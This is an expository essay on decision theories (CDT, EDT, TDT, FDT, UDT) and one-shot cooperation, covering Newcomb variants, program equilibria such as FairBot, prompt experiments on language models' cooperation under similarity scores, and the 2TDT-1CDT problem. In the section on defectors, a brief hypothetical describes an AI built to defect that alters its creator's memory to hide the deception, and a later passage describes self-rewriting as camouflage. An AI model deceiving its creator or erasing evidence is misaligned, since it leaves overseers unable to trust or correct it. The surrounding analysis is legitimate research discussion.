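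In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, which is right 99 percent of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. An agent that follows CDT or EDT and sees the million compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for the second alone, and takes both.

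An FDT agent asks what would follow from each possible output of her decision function on the input "full". Suppose she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty. If her output for "full" is "one box", she gets $1,000,000 with a probability of 0.99 and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $990,010. If it is "both boxes", she gets $1,001,000 with a probability of 0.01 and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $11,000. She takes one box. (One line in the paper adds the sight of the full box as a condition, but the calculation that follows also counts cases in which the box is empty, as equation 4 requires.)

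In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) gives weight to the possibility that the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full. Schwarz objects that she can see the million, but under FDT that fact is irrelevant to her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. In both, the agent receives something worth $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects her to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how each story is told, or to the moral ugliness of cheating a rescuer.

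The comparison is a problem for anyone who thinks that even a purely selfish traveller should pay. It gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change her mind, because she would keep the $1,000 in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against EDT from the value of information. An EDT agent expects $990,000 if the second box is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside. An FDT agent never has to pay to avoid seeing inside, because she acts as she would have committed to act.

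Equation 4 selects one act for one observation, but Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that in their preferred version of FDT, the agent compares policies instead. They add that this changes the result only in certain problems with several agents, none of which appear in the paper. In that version, the agent would choose the policy π that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π)) and then take the act that π assigns to x.

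### What still separates FDT from UDT1.1

The preferred version of FDT is very close to UDT1.1. Soares and Fallenstein had already described almost the same procedure under the name "graphical UDT". The agent uses a graph of causal and logical links in which one node represents its own algorithm. It sets that node to each policy in turn, carries the change through the graph, and picks the policy with the best result.

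| Theory | What the agent chooses | Does it update first? | How it works out the effects of another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | An act | Yes, except on facts that depend on its own computation | Intervention on a graph |
| FDT, equation 4 | An act | No | Intervention on a graph |
| FDT, preferred version | A policy | No | Intervention on a graph |
| UDT1 | An act | No | A "mathematical intuition", left unspecified |
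| UDT1.1 | A policy | No | A "mathematical intuition", left unspecified |

UDT1.1 differs from the preferred version of FDT only in the last column. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's graph-based approach and hopes instead for something closer to conditioning on logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an "evidential version of FDT" that would work this way, but set it aside because nobody has defined the necessary conditional probabilities for false mathematical statements. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) think the two theories are probably meant to capture the same kind of dependence, though they note that theories without formal definitions are hard to compare.

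Choosing by policy removes one well-known conflict between intervening and conditioning. Suppose there is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns the truth and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because her paying would be evidence that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying cannot get rid of termites.

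Suppose an agent who conditions compares policies before any letter arrives. Let p be the probability of termites. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of p × $1,000,000. A policy of paying adds (1 − p) × $1,000 to that, because the letter would come whenever the house was sound. So she also refuses, without intervening on anything. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They say the two seem to differ only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

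That conclusion is too generous for near copies, which, as Kollin argued, will defect if they intervene but may cooperate if they condition. The remaining difference between FDT and UDT is therefore small in most textbook problems, but it could decide whether an agent cooperates with a stranger who only roughly resembles it.

### Verdicts on six problems

In the transparent problem, the agent sees that both boxes are full. In the counterfactual mugging, she has lost the toss. A dagger marks a verdict that depends on how one formulates the theory.

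| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box† | One box | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box† | One box | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay† | Pay | Pay |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay† | Pay |
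| Numbered copies | No fixed answer | No fixed answer | No fixed answer | Different letters† | Different letters |

Yudkowsky and Soares give the CDT, EDT and FDT verdicts for the first four problems. In Yudkowsky's own paper, TDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with a copy, and in the 2009 post they pay the driver. The UDT1.1 verdicts come from ranking policies by the prior, assuming that the mathematical intuition links a predictor's forecast to the agent's program. For instance, the best of the four policies in the transparent problem is to take one box if the second is full and both if it is empty. This policy is worth $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

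The dagger for EDT marks a dispute among philosophers. Some argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from her choice, and so takes both boxes.

TDT's verdicts on the transparent problem and the hitchhiker both rely on Yudkowsky's rule that the agent recalculates known facts if they depend on her computation. An agent who instead conditioned on the full box would take both boxes, and one who conditioned on having reached town would keep the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues define a theory that conditions in this way, "updateful FDT", and find that its followers take both boxes in the transparent problem. The verdict on the mugging is the same with or without Yudkowsky's rule, because the coin does not depend on the agent.

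Whether an FDT agent pays in the counterfactual mugging depends on how she treats the result of the coin toss. If she treats it only as part of her observation x, her probabilities P still give heads a chance of one half, and equation 4 favours paying. If she has already used it to revise P, she refuses. Equation 4 alone does not guarantee that she pays, because Yudkowsky and Soares's general account of an agent's world model allows her to have updated it on her observations so far. But their view is also that FDT agents act as they would have committed to act, which favours leaving P unrevised.

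In the game with numbered copies, equation 4 has the same fault as UDT1. It uses separate variables for the outputs on inputs 1 and 2, and nothing makes the two copies choose different letters, so the result depends on what each copy assumes about the other. The preferred version of FDT avoids this by comparing whole policies, as UDT1.1 does.

According to the Arbital entry *Updateless decision theories*, a version of TDT that updates is suited only to problems in which the agent's payoff depends on what it does given the input it actually received. The problem of the numbered copies is not of this kind, because copy 1's payoff also depends on how the shared program responds to the number 2.

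### Why not updating makes no difference between copies in a matrix game

MacDermott and colleagues separate refusing to update from logical dependence with what they call mechanised causal graphs. In these graphs, every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision D, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which maps observations to acts. A CDT agent evaluates an act by E[U | do(D = d), Obs]. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT by E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], so the agent chooses a rule and conditions on nothing. (This is the policy version, which they adopt for simplicity.)

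The arrows can represent physical causes only, or logical links as well. In a physical graph of the copy game, changing one player's rule leaves the other's alone. If the graph includes logical links, changing the rule changes it for both players, because the same code produces both rules. Combining the two kinds of graph with the two ways of treating observations gives four theories:

| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
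|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

Refusing to update changes the verdict in the transparent problem and leaves the copy game alone. Adding logical links does the reverse.

MacDermott and colleagues generalize the second column to a "twin" version of any normal-form game. In a normal-form game, each player makes one choice without observing anything first, and a payoff matrix describes the game completely. The generalization works because a policy is just an act when there is nothing to observe, and the agent has no evidence to set aside. If two copies cooperate in such a game, they do so because their decisions depend on the same computation, an idea that TDT and FDT share with UDT.

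Updateless CDT, however, also takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant. This is because the agent in MacDermott and colleagues' updateless theories chooses a rule as well as declining to update. The predictor has examined her rule, so the rule physically causes the forecast. Her rule has no such effect on a copy of her, unless we treat the rule as part of some common source of both agents, as Barnett did with the algorithm on the whiteboard.

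### When not updating helps

Refusing to update can affect cooperation once a player learns something before choosing, but it isn't always necessary for cooperation even then. Suppose the first of Hume's farmers helps only because he predicts that the second will return the favour. His help depends on the second farmer's decision, just as the hitchhiker's ride depends on hers, so a TDT agent in the second farmer's position will return the favour after being helped.

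TDT is not enough for cooperation if chance puts the players in unequal positions. Suppose a fair coin picks either Ann or Bob, and whoever is picked may pay $1 to give the other $3. Each cares only about their own money, and both know they will adopt the same policy. Before the toss, a policy of paying if picked is worth 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 to each of them. Once the coin has picked Ann, she can only lose by paying. A TDT agent in her place keeps the money because the toss did not depend on her, while a UDT1.1 agent pays. The policy benefits Ann in expectation only because Bob follows it too, so this cooperation requires their policies to be logically dependent and the agents not to update on the toss.

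Private information can have the same effect. In the card game described earlier, a TDT agent in Alice's place shows a low card, because the draw did not depend on her, while a UDT agent keeps it hidden.

An observation can also rule out the partner. Suppose a coin decides whether Ann or Bob will ever exist, and each could spend $1 on something that the other would have valued at $3. When Ann finds that she exists, she learns that Bob never will. An agent who updates then has nobody to cooperate with, but an updateless Ann may still spend the dollar if she cares about what would have happened in Bob's world and expects that he would have done the same for her. Yudkowsky noted in a 2009 post that a UDT agent would count copies of itself even in universes it knows to be impossible, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3. By contrast, no observation rules out a partner who exists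 but is too far away to contact, so even an agent who updates can take her into account.

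## Cooperation when neither player can see the other's program

Two strangers can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without any unusual theory of rationality if each can read the other's program. In 2009, Dai and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether anything else could make cooperation possible when the programs are hidden.

### What visible programs make possible

In a program game, two people each submit a computer program to play the dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither person could do better by submitting a different program. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard found the simplest cooperative pair in the 1980s. Both people submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If one person switches to another program, the opponent's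 program defects, so the person who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

A follower of CDT could submit this program, because her choice of code causes the other program to cooperate. But Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that one extra space in the code would break the scheme. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds run by AIs, whose programs might have to differ because the funds support different causes.

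Running the opponent's code, as Danielson's programs could, risks an endless loop. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if one exists. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

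FairBot cooperates with itself, although mutual defection also looks consistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which Peano arithmetic can prove A if it can prove "if there is a proof of A, then A is true". Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of A, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes A true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it proves A, and FairBot cooperates. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages.

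FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against an exact copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
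| Copy-checker | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an even simpler program, which cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. Two such programs don't loop forever when they play each other, because each simulated program has a 1 percent chance of cooperating without running another simulation.

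Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and searching for proofs might take impossibly long. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the program game assumes rational designers and leaves open how the agent itself should reason.

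### One honest number in place of the code

Programs can cooperate with much less information than each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that see only a number measuring how different they are from each other. Suppose each player can either take 1 for herself or give the other 3. Each submits a threshold, and her program cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

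If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Her program then defects 20 percent of the time, which raises her average payoff by 0.2. But the other program defects 10 percent of the time, which lowers it by 0.3, so she does better to leave her threshold at 1.

To support cooperation, the number must be credible and informative. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if it is the same for every pair of programs, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. The number also gives each player a causal influence on the other, since changing one program changes what the other one sees. If the players can see neither the code nor a credible measure of it, neither can causally influence the other's move, and only logical dependence could justify cooperating.

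### The 2009 exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky

In a case Dai raised on LessWrong, Omega asks two skilled people to each design an AI. The AIs separately face puzzles such as Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging, then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer's reward is her AI's total score. Dai thought that people could rationally defect in a one-shot dilemma, and that both designers should therefore make their AIs defect, even if this required an exception in a timeless or updateless algorithm.

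Dai disliked exceptions, so he looked for an algorithm without them. The AI would work out what its creator would have written, given unlimited time, in a table listing the best output for every possible input. If the creator followed CDT and finished the AI before Omega made its prediction, the AI would pay Omega in the mugging but defect in the dilemma. An agent can therefore follow a plan made before the evidence arrived and still have no reason to cooperate with a stranger.

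Yudkowsky asked what was wrong with both AIs cooperating. Dai replied that he would prefer that too, but the designers' decisions were logically independent, so each would want her own AI to defect. Yudkowsky called this self-contradictory, because Dai was applying one line of reasoning to every designer to conclude that all would defect, while also holding that their decisions were independent. Anyone who predicts what strangers will do by working out the smart choice is already guessing at their programs and assuming that those programs reason alike.

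In Dai's second argument, an agent that always defects considers rewriting itself to follow TDT. If it can't prove that it has changed, others will treat it the same either way. Changing would only lead it to cooperate in some games where it would have earned more by defecting, so it stays as it is. Yudkowsky answered that holding the other player's choice constant assumes the conclusion, as holding the contents of the boxes constant does in Newcomb's problem. He conceded that an agent that starts with pure CDT would not turn itself into a full TDT agent.

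Hidden code does not establish Dai's claim that the players' decisions are independent. Players can reach the same decision without seeing each other's code, just as Hofstadter's schoolchildren get the same answer without checking each other's work. Moving the decision from the AIs to their designers does not support the claim either. If the designers reason alike, a designer who adds an exception that lets their AI defect should expect the other to add one too, and each then gets a payoff of 1.

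But Yudkowsky's reply proves less than it seems to, because predicting someone's choice is different from having that choice depend on yours. A program that always defects is perfectly predictable, but its choice doesn't depend on anyone else's. Suppose 90 percent of designers find the dominance argument convincing and will never reconsider, while the other 10 percent would follow Yudkowsky's argument if it were sound. A designer in the smaller group can predict defection with 90 percent confidence because most designers share reasoning that she has rejected. Only 10 percent of her possible partners would make a choice that depends on hers.

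Dai and Yudkowsky were closer by the end than they first appeared. Dai argued in steps that TDT agents who can't recognize one another should cooperate if a large enough share of the population is known to follow TDT, and that this share must be larger if defectors can do more damage. Yudkowsky agreed with most of the steps. He had also said that a TDT agent should defect against anyone whose choice does not depend on its own, and that if most agents choose for various unrelated reasons, the few who follow TDT should defect. They still disagreed about how common TDT-like agents would be. Yudkowsky expected agents with many different starting points to converge on something like TDT. Dai saw no reason why evolution would produce such agents, and expected an AI to defect if it met an AI of alien origin.

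### When cooperating has the higher expected utility

Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Let q be the probability that the other player's choice follows from the same reasoning as the agent's, so that the two make the same move whichever move that is. Let c be the proportion of all other possible partners who cooperate, regardless of what the agent does. Then

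EU(cooperate) = qR + (1 − q)[cR + (1 − c)S]

EU(defect) = qP + (1 − q)[cT + (1 − c)P].

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the agent should cooperate if

q(R − P) > (1 − q)[c(T − R) + (1 − c)(P − S)].

The left side is what the agent gains from cooperating if its partner's choice is linked to its own. The right side is what it loses from cooperating if the choices are not linked, either by failing to exploit a cooperator or by cooperating with a defector. A CDT agent treats every partner's move as fixed, so the left side is zero and the agent always defects.

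| T, R, P, S | Cooperation among unlinked partners (c) | Cooperate if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (the standard table) | Any | 1/2 |
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | Any | 1/5 |
| 11, 10, 1, 0 | Any | 1/10 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Hofstadter's payoffs) | None | 1/3 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Hofstadter's payoffs) | All | 1/2 |
| 3, 2, 1, −9 | None | 10/11 |

In the first three rows, an agent loses as much by failing to exploit a cooperator as by cooperating with a defector, so the threshold does not depend on c. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold rises as more of the unlinked players cooperate, because there is more to gain by exploiting them. On this argument, believing that strangers are generally nice is therefore no reason to cooperate. The last row supports Dai's point about damage, because if a lone cooperator loses 9, the agent needs to be about 91 percent sure that its partner's choice is linked to its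 own.

The 75 percent threshold that EDT gave for the standard table applies to how often the two moves match, not to q. Unlinked players also match by chance. If half of them cooperate, the moves match 75 percent of the time when q is one half, so the two thresholds agree.

A participant in the 2009 discussion suggested replacing the human designers with AIs that follow either CDT or TDT. UDT gives the same answers as TDT here, since the players have nothing to update on. If everyone's theory is public, players cooperate only when both follow UDT. If each player's theory is hidden but everyone knows that 60 percent of players follow UDT, a UDT agent expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. At 40 percent, it defects because it expects only 0.8 from cooperating and still expects 1 from defecting.

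UDT therefore recommends cooperating with a stranger only if q is high enough for the payoffs. An agent that puts q at 0.3 should defect with the standard payoffs but cooperate if mutual cooperation is worth 10. UDT does not supply the value of q, which has to come from the mathematical intuition. When one LessWrong reader asked how to weigh the link between similar but not identical agents, the reply was that this was the open part of the problem. The same reader guessed that the link between any two living humans is negligible, in which case UDT would recommend that they defect.

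### What the players must know about each other

The proportion of UDT followers in a population can be much higher than q, because a UDT agent that thinks its partner is probably not a UDT agent will defect. Suppose 70 percent of players follow UDT, but only half of those followers know this and the other half believe the figure is 20 percent. With the standard payoffs, the misinformed half defect. If the informed half know this, they can count on only 35 percent of players to reason as they do, so they defect too. Nobody cooperates, although most players would have if everyone had known the true proportion.

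Dai concluded that the players need some common knowledge of the payoffs and the relevant probabilities. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The formula does not require complete certainty at every level, but an agent estimating q should count only partners who would themselves judge q to be high enough, given what they know.

Dai also asked what evidence one AI could have about another's program if the other could fake that evidence almost perfectly. Any player can say "I follow UDT", and one who plans to defect gains by saying it. Suppose 30 percent of players are genuine and all of them send a certain signal. If every impostor can send it too, receiving it leaves q at 30 percent. The signal raises q above one half only if fewer than about 43 percent of the impostors can copy it.

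Evidence about a partner is harder to fake if the partner did not produce it. One example is evidence that the two agents share an origin. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software is routinely copied, so different people may well use near-copies of one program to act for them. An agent could learn this from sales figures, for example, without asking its partner. Kollin's objection still applies, because an agent that reasons with logical counterfactuals may treat a near-copy's choice as independent of its own.

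Past games between other players are another source of evidence. Yudkowsky imagined watching a series of dealings between pairs of alien civilizations. If the first three all ended in mutual cooperation, anyone would expect the fourth to do so too, although nothing physical connects the pairs. He took this to show that the players' decisions are logically correlated. But three pairs of unconditional cooperators would produce the same record, so an observer who has seen only mutual cooperation can't tell whether to raise her estimate of q, which favours cooperating, or of c, which does not. To find out, she would need to see how the same players treat known defectors, which PrudentBot tests by reading code.

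### Language models that are told how similar their partner is

With language models, an experimenter can vary what a player believes about its partner by changing a sentence in the prompt. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues did this with nine models in August 2026 (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*). In the prompt, they gave the standard payoffs and told each model to maximize its own points. They then described the other agent's decision-making as a certain percentage "similar to yours", explained that this meant how alike the two were in reasoning about the same strategic problem, and added that the other agent saw the same information. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and took ten samples for each decision.

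Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, the models differed widely:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0 percent; full cooperation starting somewhere between 60 and 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A peak of 70 percent at a score of 80, then none at higher scores |
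| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | A mixture of both moves at every score, with slightly more cooperation at high ones |

The first group behaved roughly as the threshold formula predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, the predicted thresholds fell from 50 percent to 20 and 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached a point between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, had no real effect.

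The models' written reasoning often contained the same calculation. Most of the models that treated the score as a probability assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, which puts the threshold at 50 percent. A few assumed that such a partner would do the opposite of whatever they did, which puts it at 75 percent. GPT-5.4 mini argued from dominance even at 100 percent similarity. Claude Haiku did the same in one sample, reasoning that two identical players would both see that defection was dominant and both defect, much as Lewis's robots do.

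Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave. Maximizing one's own payoff was important throughout. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of the samples, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. This suggests that kindness alone does not explain the models' choices. The stated reasons are weaker evidence of what did produce those choices, since a model trained on discussions of the prisoner's dilemma could write out Hofstadter's argument regardless of what determined its move.

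Several of the other results are hard to square with the idea that the models were estimating q and applying the formula:

- When the prompt attributed the similarity score to a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized the score as noise, but even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time when it reached 100.
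- Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.
- When the prompt described how *different* the players were, Gemma cooperated only at 0 percent different, and Claude never cooperated.
- In a game with three players, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.5 to each of them, so the threshold is still 50 percent. Yet DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude never did.

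In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls the cooperation that similarity scores produce "poorly grounded" because it changes little when the scores come from arbitrary random data.

The main experiment also gives the models something close to q, which is hard to find in a real game. Kundu and colleagues tried to measure similarity from the models' answers to existing test questions, but the measured similarity, and therefore the cooperation, depended heavily on which questions they used. When they measured similarity by agreement on moral dilemmas, the models earned an average of 1.73 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives 2. When they used a very hard academic exam, on which the models' answers often differed, the average was 1.02, barely more than mutual defection gives. But when the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and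 judged the similarity themselves, they rated it much higher, and the average rose to 1.62. A model's own impression that its partner is similar is therefore poor evidence for q.

The experiments also do not show that any of the models follows UDT, since EDT would recommend the same choices in a game without private observations. Kundu and colleagues offer their account as a description of behaviour and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would reason this way. Costs limited which models they tested, so the strongest models may behave differently.

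Two other studies help to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of being told that a partner is similar. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. This fits the formula, in which only the link between the choices matters. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models consistently settled into cooperation when they planned ahead and inferred for themselves whether a partner behaved as they did. Those agents could learn from a history of interactions, which two strangers who meet once and cannot see each other's programs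 do not have.

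## Defectors who cannot be told apart from cooperators

A UDT agent cooperates with a stranger if enough of its possible partners reason as it does. A partner who reasons differently can then defect against it and earn more. Dai raised this problem within a week of the theory's founding post, and it became known as 2TDT-1CDT. It came first in a list of open problems in the comments on *another attempt to explain udt*, and Dai still considered it unsolved in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

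In the original version, Omega has built two AIs that follow TDT, one to make paperclips and the other to make staples, and asks you to design a third. Omega shows your program to both AIs, then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either one whom it faces. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

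Suppose you submit a program that follows CDT. Each TDT program then has an even chance of facing the other TDT program. If it cooperates, the other one does too, so it gets 5 half of the time and averages 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1 whoever it faces. Both TDT programs therefore cooperate, and yours gets 6 by defecting. If you submitted a TDT program instead, everyone would cooperate and yours would get 5. According to Dai, you should submit the CDT program even if you follow TDT yourself, because Omega has already fixed the other two programs and they will cooperate either way.

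### The same problem in a large population

Suppose that a share q of a large population follows UDT and the rest follow CDT and always defect. Agents are paired at random for single games with the standard payoffs. Everyone knows q, but nobody can tell who follows which theory. If q is above one half, the UDT agents cooperate. A UDT agent then gets 2 from another UDT agent and 0 from a defector, so it averages 2q. A defector gets 3 from a UDT agent and 1 from another defector, so it averages 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q.

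If q is 0.9, UDT agents average 1.8 and defectors average 2.8. If the UDT agents defected too, everyone would get 1. The UDT agents therefore benefit from cooperating, but the defectors benefit more.

A few UDT agents among many CDT agents gain no such advantage, because q is too low for them to cooperate and everyone gets 1.

The gap matters more if payoffs determine reproduction. Suppose each agent leaves offspring of its own type in proportion to its payoff. The average payoff across the whole population is 1 + q, so the share of UDT agents in the next generation is 2q² / (1 + q):

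| Generation | Share of UDT agents | Average UDT payoff | Average defector payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 85% | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 78% | 1.57 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the fifth generation, UDT agents are a minority and defect like everyone else. Everyone then gets the same payoff, so the shares stop changing. If the population changed gradually instead of in whole generations, the UDT agents' share would stop falling at one half. They would survive but no longer cooperate. If chance pushed their share back above one half, they would cooperate again and the defectors would regain their advantage.

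Making cooperation more valuable does not solve this. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, UDT agents keep cooperating until their share falls to one fifth. Until then, defectors still earn 1 point more than UDT agents in every generation, but the decline is slower because that point is a smaller part of the total.

### Did the defectors choose better?

In the 2009 discussion, one participant said that two people skilled enough to build AIs that share their preferences would probably cooperate. Dai asked what would happen if a brain lesion made one of them defect without affecting his skill. The defector would profit at everyone else's expense.

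Another participant imagined two parallel universes, each with a large population of TDT agents. Alice is born in one and follows TDT like her neighbours. Bob is born in the other, but a random mutation makes him follow CDT. Both play many games with neighbours who can't tell what theory they follow. Alice gets 2 per game and Bob gets 3. The participant asked what would stop evolution from producing more Bobs.

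The reply was that the man with the lesion was merely lucky. Nobody can get the same benefit by deciding to give himself a lesion, because similar people would make the same decision and everyone would end up defecting. Yudkowsky added that the lesion has to be rare and unpredictable. If enough designers had one, TDT agents would no longer trust strangers.

Dai then described a defector who needs no lesion. Suppose Yudkowsky persuades nearly everyone to build TDT agents, but one stubborn person only pretends to agree and builds an AI that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The AI then alters its creator's memory to remove all evidence of the deception. Dai argued that in a large population, somebody is bound to resist persuasion in this way. But this shows only that some defector is likely to exist. If someone whom Yudkowsky had persuaded decided to become that defector, others like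 her would make the same decision.

The appeal to luck is awkward for defenders of UDT, however, because causal decision theorists dismiss one-boxers' winnings in much the same way. Dai wondered whether asking why "stupid" agents win the dilemma was like a two-boxer asking why one-boxers keep getting rich. Yudkowsky compared an unconditional defector to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. The cardboard sometimes wins, but that does not make it smarter than a TDT agent. He conceded that cardboard marked "take one box" does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

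A defender of UDT can reply that the two cases differ. Anyone who faces Newcomb's predictor can take one box, and those who do usually get the million. Alice cannot get Bob's 3 points by defecting, because her neighbours reason as she does and would defect too, leaving her with 1. But this reply relies on the logical dependence that a causal decision theorist rejects. On the causal view, Alice could have had 3 points, just as a one-boxer could have had another $1,000. Comparing winnings therefore cannot settle the dispute. If the comparison favours one-boxers, it also favours Bob, unless one already accepts UDT's account of what each agent could have done.

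One commenter suspected that Bob gains from belonging to a small group, not from following CDT. Suppose everyone follows UDT, but 99 percent of agents are in blue rooms and 1 percent are in red ones. If agents in red rooms defected and those in blue rooms cooperated, red-room agents would average 2.98 and blue-room agents 1.98. But an agent choosing a policy before it learned the colour of its room would expect only 1.99 from this, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated. UDT1.1 agents would therefore cooperate in both rooms. Bob has an advantage only because his choice is not part of a policy he shares with his neighbours.

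### Relative payoffs and deterrence

A UDT agent who averages 1.8 has no reason to regret cooperating just because someone else averages 2.8. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each player wants a high payoff for itself, not a higher payoff than the others get. If an agent cared about its rank, the numbers in the table would no longer represent its utilities.

This is a good answer to the charge that UDT agents make a mistake, but it works less well if payoffs in one game affect later games. Dai pointed out that if defectors can turn their gains into more copies of themselves or more resources, even one defector could start a process that ends with defectors owning everything. A UDT agent that cares about those later effects should include them in its payoffs, and may then refuse to cooperate unless it is almost certain that there are no defectors. An agent that cares only about the present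 game should still cooperate. In the population above, each generation of UDT agents can choose correctly by its own standards while the group declines.

UDT agents might instead defect on purpose to discourage others from becoming defectors. Yudkowsky suggested this for Dai's original game. If the two TDT programs would defect whenever you submitted a CDT program, you would get 1 for submitting CDT and 5 for submitting TDT, so you would submit TDT. This works only if the TDT programs have access to your program and you anticipate their response.

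Neither condition holds in Bob's case. His neighbours can't tell that he is a defector, and a mutation does not respond to incentives. If they all defected to punish him, they would lower their own payoff from almost 2 to 1 without preventing the next mutation. The policy would be worthwhile only if defectors arose from decisions it could influence.

Even in Omega's game, the threat may fail. Dai argued that if you follow TDT, play the game yourself, and can rewrite your own program first, you might turn yourself into a CDT agent before the others see your code. Yudkowsky objected that any reason to do this would also be a reason simply to defect. Dai answered that rewriting yourself provides camouflage, because if most players had followed CDT from the start, the TDT programs could not tell you apart from them or single you out for punishment. Nesov replied that the camouflage might lose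 credibility if many agents tried it. Yudkowsky admitted that his theory had no settled account of which side's threat would prevail.

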